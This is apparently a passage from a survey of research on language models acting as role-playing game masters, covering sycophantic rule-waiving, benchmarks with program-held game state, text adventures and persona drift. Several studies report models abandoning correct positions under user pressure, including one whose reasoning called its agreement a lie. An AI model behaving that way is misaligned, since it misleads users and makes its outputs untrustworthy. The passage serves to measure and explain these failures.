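A better test would compare how a model responds to the same argument when it comes from a user and when it doesn't. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) did this with multiple-choice questions. A model first answered a question, then saw another model's reasoning for a different answer. In one condition, the user presented this reasoning as a rebuttal. In the other, the model compared the two answers side by side as a neutral judge. When GPT-4.1's first answer was right, it switched to the wrong one 23.5% of the time when the user argued for it and 13.4% of the time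 as a judge. Seven of the eight models switched more often in response to the user, while GPT-4o-mini switched more often as a judge.

For GPT-4.1, more than half of the effect remained when there was no user to please. That share is approximate because the two conditions also differed in layout, and all eight models are now old. Still, both the argument and the person making it probably contribute to false passes.

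More direct evidence for accommodation comes from what models write before they answer. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user insist on a false belief for up to 25 turns. In the cases they analysed where models gave in, the reasoning still contained the correct position 50% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight, although its reasoning had described agreeing as a lie. A game master could similarly waive a roll while its reasoning still mentions the wet tiles. The written reasons in CoC-Seduce are less useful for checking this because the answer format puts them after the yes or no, so they may only justify a decision already made.

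If accommodation is part of the cause, instructions should be able to reduce it. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested this on newer models in five-turn conversations about everyday matters such as work and family. With a basic system prompt, GPT-6 Astra gave in to unsupported claims or offered undeserved praise in 27.4% of the conversations. A prompt that put accuracy first cut this to 3.1%, and the other seven models improved too. But the same prompt made most of the models colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to respond properly to the user's feelings in 41.8% of the conversations that tested this, up from 5.5%. Equally strict instructions might make a game master enforce every roll but also make the game unenjoyable.

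### From one ruling to a whole session

Suppose that a session contains 30 actions that need a roll, that the game master wrongly waives each one with a probability of 9.26%, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one unearned success is

1 − (1 − 0.0926)³⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95%, and the player should expect nearly three. The result depends heavily on the model. It is 58% at DeepSeek-V3.2's rate and 99.9% at GPT-5.4's. Working it out for each of the 22 models and then averaging gives about 88%, because the worst models can't go above 100%.

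A single-round test cannot confirm these figures for a real session. The average gives the four styles equal weight, but few players argue at length from their expertise or the physics of rain on half of their rolls. At the average rate for neutral statements, the chance of at least one unearned success over 30 rolls would be 67%.

The errors are unlikely to be independent either. If the game master waives one roll, its reply stays in the conversation, and the player can point to it the next time. A firm ruling also stays in the conversation and may make the game master more likely to enforce the rule again. Errors would then cluster in fewer sessions, with several in each.

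Deciding whether to call for a roll is also harder in a session. CoC-Seduce states the danger in a sentence or two and asks the model directly whether to roll. During play, the model has to notice without being asked that an action needs a roll, while also telling the story. The detail that makes the action dangerous, such as rain, may have been introduced 40 turns earlier.

Players can also keep arguing with a ruling, and models give in more often as the argument continues. Claude Sonnet 5 was among the most resistant models in CoC-Seduce, with a false-pass rate of 3.6%. But in the experiment by Tang and colleagues, it endorsed the user's false belief on 42% of the questions by turn 5 and on 74% by turn 25, although it was also the judge. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 25% to 65% over the same turns. Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of the sycophantic failures their judge cited came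 after the first reply, partly because their simulated users held back some of their pressure until later turns.

However, pressure in a first message can be more effective than pressure applied later. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which models agreed more often with an opinion in the opening prompt than with one raised later as an objection. Full sessions with an adversarial player, like those of Ma and colleagues, include persistent pressure, but their auditor doesn't check dice rolls. The CoC-Seduce rates apply most directly to systems in which a separate judge model screens each player input before the narrator sees it, because such a judge also rules on one action at a time. The game master that Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues built in *CriticaLLM* (2026) works this way.

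## Play inside a program that holds the true game state

The audits of whole sessions relied on language models to notice contradictions, and CoC-Seduce relied on expert Keepers to decide the right ruling in advance. When a game runs inside a program, many errors can be caught without either. The program stores each character's health, position and possessions as exact values, so checking a statement that a goblin has 3 hit points left takes one comparison. The check misses contradictions about anything the program doesn't store. For example, if it has no variable for height, the narration can make the goblin tall on one turn and short on the next without being flagged.

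Researchers have given language models three roles alongside programs that hold the true game state. A simulator works out the next state of the world, and the program checks its answer. A referee decides what should happen but can carry it out only through the program. A player only chooses moves in a world that the program runs.

### A game made of variables and events

In *RPGBench*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2025) had models write small role-playing games and then run them. Each game has a setting, a player character, one main non-player character and an objective. It also has state variables, which are numbers such as a skill level or one character's trust in another. Each variable has a starting value, a minimum and a maximum.

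Events change the variables. An event has a condition for starting, a condition for succeeding, and effects that follow from success or failure. Further conditions end the game in victory or defeat. The locked cellar at Ilse's inn could look like this:

| Event: pick the cellar lock | |
|---|---|
| Can start if | cellar_open = 0 |
| Succeeds if | lockpicking ≥ 10 |
| On success | cellar_open becomes 1 |
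| On failure | corrow_trust falls by 1 |

Suppose Ilse's lockpicking is 8. If the game master reports that she opens the lock, it makes what Yu and colleagues call an event condition error. If it reports a failure but leaves Corrow's trust unchanged, it makes a variable update error. A short program can detect both, regardless of how good the prose is. This format uses no dice, so the same state and event always give the same result.

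That also lets a program test a whole game before anyone plays it. In the game creation task, five models each received the Wikipedia pages of 100 fictional characters and had to write a game around each one. The checker began at a game's starting state, tried every event whose starting condition held, and recorded the resulting states. It repeated this from each new state until it found no new ones or had explored 10 million. A game was valid if the search reached every event, at least one victory and at least one defeat.

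GPT-4o wrote 49 valid games out of 100, DeepSeek V3 wrote 38, Gemini 2.0 Flash 33 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one, mainly because 95% of its answers failed the format check, often with a note that the output would be too long. The other models usually formatted their games correctly but made errors in the logic. The checker found no way to win about a third of GPT-4o's correctly formatted games, a flaw that a person reading the game's description would probably miss.

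### Keeping the books while telling the story

The game simulation task used the 125 valid games. A model received the complete game, including all the rules. On each turn, it listed the events that started or ended, narrated them, offered the player three actions, and wrote the new value of every variable. A simulated player picked an action at random, and sessions stopped after ten turns.

In the table, a turn counts as correct only if it contains no error of either type. The last column is an LLM judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interesting the narration was.

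| Model | Correct turns | Events with a condition error | Variables updated wrongly | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.5% | 9.4% | 3.4% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 69.3% | 8.8% | 4.7% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.4% | 8.1% | 8.5% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.7% | 16.5% | 15.3% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.4% | 20.1% | 30.2% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.2% | 16.1% | 28.4% | 0.42 |
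| GPT-4o mini | 14.7% | 12.6% | 14.8% | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% | 6.2% | 30.8% | 0.72 |

All eight models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. The pattern of errors is more useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet told the most interesting stories and made the fewest mistakes about which events could happen, but it got almost a third of the variables wrong. It also scored highest (0.991) when an LLM judge compared the narration with a list of facts about the main character. The judge may well have been right, because it was checking the character's biography and not the variables. But someone who saw only the judge's scores would have picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the most reliable game master of the eight, even though nearly nine in ten of its turns contained an error.

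Human ratings didn't give a clear answer on subjective qualities such as interest either. Across 20 of the sessions, the judge's interest scores had a correlation of 0.14 with those of human raters, whose scores had a correlation of 0.51 with one another. One rater disliked combat and marked down any session with a lot of it. The check on variables avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on raters' opinions.

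When Yu and colleagues ran GPT-4o in longer sessions, its share of correct turns fell from 69.3% over ten turns to 67.9% over 15, 67.4% over 20 and 66.8% over 25. These figures are averages over the whole session, so they understate the decline in later turns. If the first ten turns of the longer sessions went as well as the ten-turn sessions did, GPT-4o got about 65% of the later turns right, with no clear trend between turn 11 and turn 25. The decline is small, and Yu and colleagues give no margin of error. They suggest that the longer context made the rules harder to apply. Another possible explanation is that the events available later in a game are more complicated.

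The starting accuracy matters more than the decline. If GPT-4o gets 69.3% of turns right and its errors are independent, it would get through ten turns without a mistake less than 3% of the time.

Making the model's word choice more random had a larger effect than the extra turns. When Yu and colleagues raised the randomness setting from 0.2 to 0.8, the share of correct turns fell to 64.3%, while interest rose from 0.50 to 0.54.

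### Letting the program carry out the actions

In RPGBench, the model tracks the variables and the program only checks its work. *Setting the DC* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the program a larger role in its simulator, D&D Agents, which runs Dungeons & Dragons combat with language models as the game master, the heroes and the monsters. The models can write any text, but they can change the state of the fight only by calling functions.

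To have a goblin shoot the paladin, the game master first queries the state of the fight and moves the goblin if necessary, according to ScienceBlog's *What Happens When ChatGPT Rolls the Dungeons & Dragons Dice*. One function checks whether anything blocks the shot, and another rolls the dice for the attack. If the arrow hits, a third subtracts the damage, allowing for any resistance the paladin has. The game master then reviews temporary conditions, resets the goblin's resources and ends its turn. The functions have preconditions. For example, the goblin must still have an action available.

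This makes some errors impossible. The game master can't send an arrow through a wall by describing it, or decide for itself that the shot hit. It also couldn't have skipped the roll at the cellar door if the only function for opening the door without a key rolled the dice.

Other errors survive in a milder form. Models sometimes checked whether an attack was valid, were told it wasn't, and attempted it anyway. They also sometimes looked up an enemy's hit points, found that it was already dead, and didn't switch to a living one. The stored state stays correct, so the model wastes an action instead of creating a contradiction. The narration is harder to control, because the model can still write that a goblin collapses even when a function has kept its hit points from changing.

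Avrae, a simpler system, is a bot that runs Dungeons & Dragons combat on the chat service Discord and takes typed commands, such as one to attack a named target with a longbow. Delafuente, Honraopatil and Martin (2025), in *Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?*, asked two small models with 8 billion parameters to write the next command in 4,071 situations from real games. About 99% of the commands had the right format. But with the first prompt, only 55% of one model's commands and 45% of the other's named an attack or spell that the character had and a target that was present. A second prompt, which added an example of a spell and an instruction to choose from the character's own attacks and spells, raised the figures to 87% and 72%. A program can catch the invalid names by checking them against lists of the character's attacks and spells and the targets present.

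### Results from D&D Agents

Zeng and colleagues made 27 scenarios from three battles in a published adventure, *Lost Mine of Phandelver*, by varying the four heroes and their power level. Each scenario lasted ten turns, according to Live Science's *How well can AI and humans work together?*

They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and a GPT model that was almost certainly GPT-4o. ScienceBlog, Semafor and the detailed account by Petrova (2026), *Researchers are using Dungeons & Dragons to find the breaking points*, all call it GPT-4o, while UC San Diego's press release, *From Chatbots to Dice Rolls*, and Live Science call it GPT-4, an older model. A fourth model, with open weights and 120 billion parameters, couldn't keep track of which character it was playing and produced no valid sessions.

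Automated judges scored the sessions on six axes, and their scores correlated closely with human ratings, at 0.96 to 0.98. Function usage measures whether the model called the right functions, and parameter fidelity measures whether it filled in their parameters correctly. Acting quality covers staying in character, and tactical optimality covers making sensible choices in the fight. State tracking measures whether the model remembered what was going on, and function efficiency penalises redundant queries.

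Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest on most measures, GPT-4o was close behind, and DeepSeek-V3 was well below both. Errors about the state of the fight affected 1% of Claude's actions and 4.3% of DeepSeek's.

All the models got worse as sessions went on. IFLScience's *Scientists Forced AI Language Models To Play Dungeons & Dragons* quotes the researchers describing "progressive degradation in long-horizon scenarios". Petrova adds that mistakes about health and position became more common as the conversation history grew. This is surprising in ten-turn sessions, because the models could always get the exact answer with one function call, so missing information can't explain the decline. More likely, the models relied on what they had read earlier instead of calling the function again, or called it and then ignored the result, as they did with the dead enemies.

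A designer could include the current state in the model's input on every turn, as a newer benchmark does, so that the model doesn't have to request it.

### Fights with only legal moves

*DungeonBench* (Ismayilov, Kara and Oktay, 2026) also uses Dungeons & Dragons combat, but the model plays only the heroes. At each decision, the program shows it the complete state of the fight and a numbered list of its legal actions, sometimes more than 1,000. The model can look up rules before picking one. It doesn't have to keep track of hit points and can't cast a spell it doesn't have, so any failure must come from poor judgement or misreading what it was shown.

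In 20 single fights, each played three times, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 83% and GPT-5.5 won 82%. Grok 4.3 won 72%, and DeepSeek V4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each won 68%. The benchmark also has five "days" of three to five consecutive fights, with the heroes' wounds and used-up spells carrying over from one fight to the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each cleared two of the five days, DeepSeek V4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each cleared one, and Grok 4.3 cleared none.

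Ismayilov and colleagues conclude that linked fights expose weaknesses in managing resources. The clear rates alone don't show this. A model that wins each fight with a probability of 83% would win four in a row only

0.83⁴ ≈ 0.47

or 47% of the time, even if every fight began with fresh heroes. Over five days, that makes between two and three clears, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had two. The same sum for DeepSeek V4 gives about one, which is what it got. With a single attempt at each day, any extra penalty for poor planning is too small to see.

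Tracking the state correctly does not ensure that a model uses it to pursue the game's goals. Of the 76 single fights the models lost, 38 ended with the whole party defeated. In 25 others, the party was almost unharmed but had failed at something else the scenario required, such as reaching a point on the map before the enemy. All the models failed one of the five days in this way, with their heroes still standing. Similarly, in NCP-Bench, GPT-5.2 kept a session free of conflicts for 73 turns but barely moved the plot.

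### Hundreds of moves in old text adventures

Unlike DungeonBench, which gives the model everything it needs to know, text adventures require it to remember. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 25 games by Infocom, the leading publisher of interactive fiction in the 1980s, including the *Zork* trilogy. A human player can need more than 30 hours to finish one of these games.

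On each turn, the model reads the game's latest output, writes a brief line of reasoning and types one command. Each run lasts up to 500 commands, and the model's input always includes the entire history, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. The model can't use outside tools such as a notepad. The game's program keeps the true state. Phan and colleagues measured progress by the share of essential checkpoints the model had passed.

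No model finished any of the 25 games without hints. GPT-5 got furthest, with average progress of 37.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 33.9%. When the models also received the official hint booklets, GPT-5 reached 71.2% and finished five games. GPT-5 did slightly better with 800 commands instead of 500, reaching 41.2% without hints and 75.1% with them.

Some failures were failures of memory. In *Zork I*, models dropped a matchbook in the Atlantis Room and later treated the Studio as the place they had left it. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get back down, although they only had to retrace their route and the directions they had taken on the way up were still in the conversation. The models also went round in circles, and they repeated old commands more often as the history grew. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, adds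 that every leading model struggled in the maze in *Zork I*.

But memory can't account for most of the missing progress. The booklets nearly doubled GPT-5's progress, even though they make the context longer and contain hints about puzzles but nothing about where the player left the matchbook. The puzzles must therefore have caused much of GPT-5's difficulty without the booklets.

The test was also easier because the program saved the game after every command, so the model could return to any earlier point if it died or got stuck. Without this option, progress fell by more than ten percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A game master can't go back in this way, because a player who has seen the cellar door open will notice if that event is undone.

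### How much newer models have improved

The TextQuests scores are from August 2025, and language models have become much better at playing games since then. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

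DungeonBench also includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so its win rates may be just as out of date. Not every new model shows the improvement, however. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that ARC Prize tested in October 2026, scored 2.82%.

ARC-AGI-3 has no long text to remember, so it isn't a direct test of how a current model would fare in *Zork*. A homemade text adventure comes closer, though it has only ten rooms and three keys. Its main puzzle is a room that the player must rotate with a crank. In *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (2026), James reports that recent models all failed to work the puzzle out, even with software that stored a map and an inventory for them and made them predict the result of each action. Since the models could read the map and inventory, forgetting was probably not the main problem. James reports the first success in a later post, *Claude Opus 5 just beat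 my text based adventure game*.

### Replacing the program with a model

A simulator has to predict everything that happens in a game, whereas a player has to predict only what its own actions will do. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) measured how well GPT-4 could simulate 31 small text games about everyday science. The model received a complete, correct list of the game's objects and their properties, usually with the rules, along with one action by the player, and had to write out the state that followed. The researchers compared its answer with the state the real game produced.

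The study separated changes caused directly by the player's action from changes caused by the world. If the player turns on a tap, the tap being on is a direct change, while a cup in the sink filling with water is a change caused by the world. GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of the direct changes and 49.7% of those caused by the world. Its best score was 59.9% when it had to predict both together, and 73.9% when the right answer was that nothing changed. Many of the errors involved properties that required arithmetic, such as temperature.

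People found the task easier. On five games where GPT-4 had done especially badly, four of the researchers averaged 80%, against 49% for GPT-4.

The 59.9% is for a single step from a correct starting point. Wang and colleagues note that if a simulator had to build on its own answers, the chance of a fully correct state after ten steps would be

0.599¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or less than 1%. For storytelling this is too pessimistic, because one wrong property makes the whole state count as wrong, and a player may never ask how warm the bathwater is. The weakness with changes that come from the world is more worrying for a game master. A candle should burn down and the tide should come in while the player is busy with something else, and no player input will remind the model of either.

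These results are dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old. Callison-Burch and colleagues had also reported a similar figure, 58%, two years earlier, although their model's input included the states from previous turns. More recently, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described how GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the state. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. To plan that efficiently, it almost certainly had to predict the effects of its actions well.

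However, the model was playing the game, not simulating it, and the real game corrected it after every move. In WSE-bench, GPT-5.6-sol ran the world itself and contradicted its story on only about one turn in a thousand. But it was free to invent what happened next, whereas Wang and colleagues required the one state that the game's code would produce. Neither result is a new score for the simulator task, but together they make it very unlikely that 59.9% is anywhere near the current limit.

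A model can also write the game as a program that runs each turn, instead of simulating the turns itself. RPGBench's game creation task works this way. Mistakes are then easier to find because a checker can search the whole game before play starts.

### From one role to another

Suppose a model playing *Zork I* wrongly remembers leaving the matchbook in the Studio. When it goes there, the game describes the room's contents, and the model can correct itself. If a game master working only from the conversation makes the same mistake, no program can correct it. The story now places the matchbook in the Studio, and it contains a contradiction unless the player objects. A model that often forgets things as a player will therefore probably be an unreliable game master on its own. A high score as a player is weaker evidence that a model would be a reliable game master, because the score depends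 partly on the program's corrections.

A game master's poor results as a simulator matter less if an engine keeps the game state. DeepSeek-V3 got 15.3% of the variables wrong in RPGBench, where it kept the state itself, and made state errors in 4.3% of its actions in D&D Agents, where a program kept the state. The games and units differ, so the size of the gap means little. Measuring how much an engine helps would require testing the same game with and without one.

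None of these tests includes a player who argues. In RPGBench the player picks from a menu at random, and in DungeonBench a simple program controls the enemies. Game masters built on function calls have also run games for people, who can type anything. An engine will keep the goblin at 3 hit points no matter what a player types, but the model still chooses which function to call. If the model accepts a player's argument that an imperial scout needs no roll to jump between two roofs, it may not call the function that rolls the dice.

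## Measurements of character over long conversations

Researchers measure persona drift by assessing the same character at several points in a conversation and comparing the results. Corrow, an innkeeper, may sound like a different man by turn 60 even if he has broken no rule and contradicted no fact. A program can't store his bad temper as an exact value, as it can a goblin's hit points.

### Asking the same questions again

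One way to measure character is a short interview. Before the conversation starts, the researcher asks the model to say, in character, what the character worries about or wants, and asks the same questions again some turns later.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, turn the difference between the answers into a number. They use an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If *A*₀ is the answer before the conversation, *A*ₜ the answer at turn *t* and *E* the embedding model, then

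drift at turn *t* = 1 − cos(*E*(*A*₀), *E*(*A*ₜ))

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose Corrow's first answer has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and his later answer has (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the drift is 0.04.

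A larger distance may reflect a change that the story caused, such as Corrow's gratitude for his daughter's rescue. Luo and Laban's questions cover a character's concerns, emotions and motivations, and the formula can't distinguish changes the story explains from those without a cause. The distance can also be small when a character contradicts himself. "I would lend a stranger my key" and "I would never lend a stranger my key" share most of their words, so their vectors may lie close together.

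The measure works better for comparing two systems that run the same characters through the same kind of conversation. Luo and Laban did this with pairs of models, one playing a client with a persona and the other an adviser. An ordinary transcript labels each line "user" or "assistant", and the right label depends on which model is about to speak. Luo and Laban stored only who had said what, then relabelled every line as "self" or "partner" for whichever model was speaking next.

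The tests covered 50 personas, each in three conversations of up to 20 messages. Relabelling lowered average drift by between 0.006 and 0.042, depending on the model and the type of question. The smallest reduction, for DeepSeek-V3.2's answers about motivation, could have been due to chance. Relabelling had a much clearer effect on echoing, in which one model adopts its partner's role. In sampled conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, human annotators found echoing in 82% of those with ordinary transcripts and none of those with relabelling.

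Some of what looks like persona drift is therefore confusion about who is speaking. A game master talking to one human player already has a correctly labelled transcript. The problem is more likely in systems that give each non-player character its own model call, as those in WSE-bench do.

### A hundred turns in character

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) followed eight fictional characters for just over 100 turns, including the conceited hunter Gaston, the vampire Lestat and the murderous computer HAL 9000. Seven models played them: Gemini 2.5 Flash, plus a small and a large version each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron (4 billion to 49 billion parameters). Each model also held the same conversations without a persona, to show its default behaviour.

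The conversations were either interviews or task conversations. In interviews, almost every question was about the character, such as where it grew up or what fear it had overcome. In task conversations, the inputs came from real users of AI systems, who wanted things like a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon, and the model had to help while staying in character. Every conversation ran twice, with the inputs in a different order each time, for a total of 36 per model.

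Asking test questions during a conversation could change how it continues, so the researchers asked them after the conversation had finished. They chose ten evenly spaced points in each conversation, from before the first turn to after the last. At each point, they gave the model the conversation so far and one test question, then recorded its answer. They returned to the same point for each new question, so the answers never became part of the conversation.

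The table shows how the models' behaviour changed while they were playing characters.

| Measure | Method | Interviews | Task conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of each reply | An LLM judge rates knowledge, style and staying in character from 1 to 5 | Clearly lower only near the end | Clearly lower from turn 7 |
| Personality | 44 questions about five broad traits, scored against the character's known profile | Moves away from the character | Moves away from the character and further towards the default |
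| Questions about the character's life and expertise | The judge compares the answer with a reference | Worse | Worse |
| General requests | The judge compares the answer with a reference | Better | Better, then loses some of the gain |
| Exact constraints on the reply | A program checks them | No clear trend | Slight decline, mostly within the margin of error |
| Harmful requests | Share refused | More refusals | More refusals |
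| Harmless requests that sound harmful | Share refused | More refusals | Fewer refusals |

As the conversations grew longer, the models behaved more as they did without a persona, rather than becoming erratic. To measure this, Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a program that finds sets of words typical of one group of texts but not another. When Gemini played Gaston, one typical set was "Gaston" and "fights", while its replies without a persona typically contained the words in "as an AI". After the full conversation, the program found 41% fewer sets that distinguished replies with a persona from replies without one, give or take about five percentage points.

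This return to default behaviour explains why some of the scores improved. Before any conversation, Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, gave advice when asked how to kill someone painfully. After 102 turns of interview, it gave the safer response and refused, because it had stopped playing the character. When the researchers asked the same Lestat what kind of drug crack is, he replied that he was "programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant".

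A lack of space in the context window can't explain the drift. The longest conversations ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, and the context windows held between 131,000 and a million, so every model still had its persona description and the whole conversation in its input. Greater length alone doesn't explain why the task conversations did worse either, since the difference remained when the researchers compared conversations with the same number of tokens.

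Larger models drifted less, though even the largest lost some fidelity. Luz de Araujo and colleagues grouped the models into three sizes, with Gemini as the largest. The score for questions about the character fell by about 18 percentage points less with each step up in size.

The judge was more reliable on some measures than others. One of the researchers rated 250 items by hand and compared the results with the judge's using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.96 for refusals, 0.44 for questions about the character and only 0.12 for general requests, where both answers were often equally good. The improvement on general requests is therefore doubtful, but the rise in refusals is well supported.

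A game session falls between the two kinds of conversation. The player's inputs usually stay inside the fiction, as the interview questions did, but the game master also has to carry out tasks, such as applying the rules. Drift would probably be slower than in the task conversations and faster than in the interviews.

### Reminders and their timing

Newer models drift too. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 14 turns (28 messages).

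After every two turns, four LLM judges read only the latest four messages and rated the student on 18 symptoms from a standard questionnaire, for a total between 0 and 54. Without any intervention, the average total fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last, so the student showed few signs of the condition by turn 14.

Leins and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt, and the second repeated the whole persona description. They gave these two either on a fixed schedule, after turns 4, 8 and 12, or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from the first reading. They used the third only when the score had moved that far. A separate model compared the student's latest symptom ratings with the first ones, then wrote a few sentences about what to correct.

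| Intervention | When | Typical number | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed schedule | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | When drift appears | 5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed schedule | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | When drift appears | 4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | When drift appears | 3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

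Sending reminders only after drift appeared gave no reliable overall advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule, and it didn't reduce the number of reminders. This kind of monitor can react only after the character has changed.

The last column counts the decline from turn 4 onwards, because no intervention came earlier. Students given the specific correction then lost only about 0.3 points per reading, or 1.6 points over the remaining five readings. Most of their total loss of 7.7 points must therefore have come between turns 2 and 4. By the same calculation, the students without any intervention lost about 8 of their 20 points in those two turns. Designers who want to prevent drift should probably intervene much earlier than turn 4.

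The reminders also wore off quickly. Each stayed in the conversation for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, the score hardly changed from one reading to the next when a reminder came between them, but it fell by about five points when none did. Part of that gap comes from the steep early decline, before any reminders. In a separate set of conversations with five reminders instead of three, the total decline was only slightly smaller.

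Some of the fall in scores may reflect a change of subject rather than drift. A student who has finished describing the maths lesson has fewer occasions to mention losing track of it. But this can't explain the whole fall, because the interventions raised the scores in the same scenario.

The 87% probably overstates how well specific correction would work elsewhere. The model that wrote the corrections could see the ratings for all 18 symptoms, and the same ratings then determined whether the correction had worked. The four models under test were also the judges, and their close agreement with one another doesn't show that a psychologist would agree with them. Still, the result suggests a practical design for a game, in which a second model could notice that Corrow has been polite for three replies and tell the game master to make him refuse the next request.

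### Why characters fade

The full persona was in the model's system prompt throughout, so repeating it gave the model no new information. Repeating it still helped, which suggests that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows.

In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026). Li's team gave an early explanation, proposing fading attention as a cause. When a language model writes a token, it distributes a fixed total of weight, called attention, over the tokens before it. If it spread this weight evenly, a persona description of 600 tokens would receive 10% of it in a context of 6,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 60,000. According to Leins and colleagues, Li's team also designed a change to the model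 that guarantees the system prompt a minimum share of attention.

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, measured attention in Qwen3-8B in scenes of 6 to 24 turns. They split the model's input into the character profile, the conversation history and the model's own output. They then calculated each part's lift, meaning its share of attention divided by its share of the text. A part with a lift of 1 gets attention in proportion to its length.

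For well-known characters, the profile's lift rose slightly, from 0.68 in the shortest scenes to 0.75 in the longest, so the attention it received relative to its length did not decline. Its total share of attention could still fall, however. If the input doubles in length and the profile stays the same, that share drops by almost half, even with the higher lift.

Over the same range, the lift of the conversation history fell from 3.57 to 1.78, while that of the model's own output rose from 65 to 72. Jun and colleagues conclude that the model comes to rely less on the conversation and more on what it has written itself. If Corrow is a little too polite in one reply, that reply could make the next one more polite. But the evidence for this shift is weak. A part of the text that keeps the same length and the same share of attention will gain lift because the rest has grown. The measurements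 also come from a single small model, and attention weights don't show what caused a reply.

Ko and Geiping provide indirect support for this kind of feedback. They had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Debates between two copies of the same model settled into a style typical of that model, even when neither copy had a side to defend. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's style, but not equally. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano's style changed easily. A player's writing style might make a character drift in the same way, but the debates involved no human users or fictional characters.

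None of this explains why characters drift towards a helpful assistant in particular. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the cause inside three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five different prompts per role, and asked it 240 questions under each prompt. They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it answers, and averaged them for each role.

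In all three models, the roles differed most along one dimension. Roles such as reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The models' default behaviour was close to the consultant end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations in default mode minus the average over all the roles the models played fully. When they pushed the activations slightly away from the Assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily, which is evidence that the axis affects behaviour.

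Lu and colleagues mostly studied drift in the opposite direction, away from the Assistant. Users' emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature caused this drift, whereas coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the models in their default mode. This fits the results of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, whose characters faded faster when they had to supply recipes and travel plans. The subject of a conversation therefore affects the direction of drift, and not every long conversation moves toward the Assistant.

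The way models play villains is further evidence that training pulls characters towards a pleasant default. Jun and colleagues had five models play 211 characters, and on average every model played the immoral ones worse. They also compared versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from before and after it was trained on which answers people prefer. Scores for fidelity to the character, out of 100, rose slightly from 15.9 to 16.7 in scenes with mostly moral characters, but fell from 13.4 to 7.0 in scenes with mostly immoral ones. Because the two versions share their earlier training, the preference stage is very likely responsible. This shows a weakness in playing villains at any point, not a decline over time, but it would make a surly innkeeper harder to sustain than a kind one.

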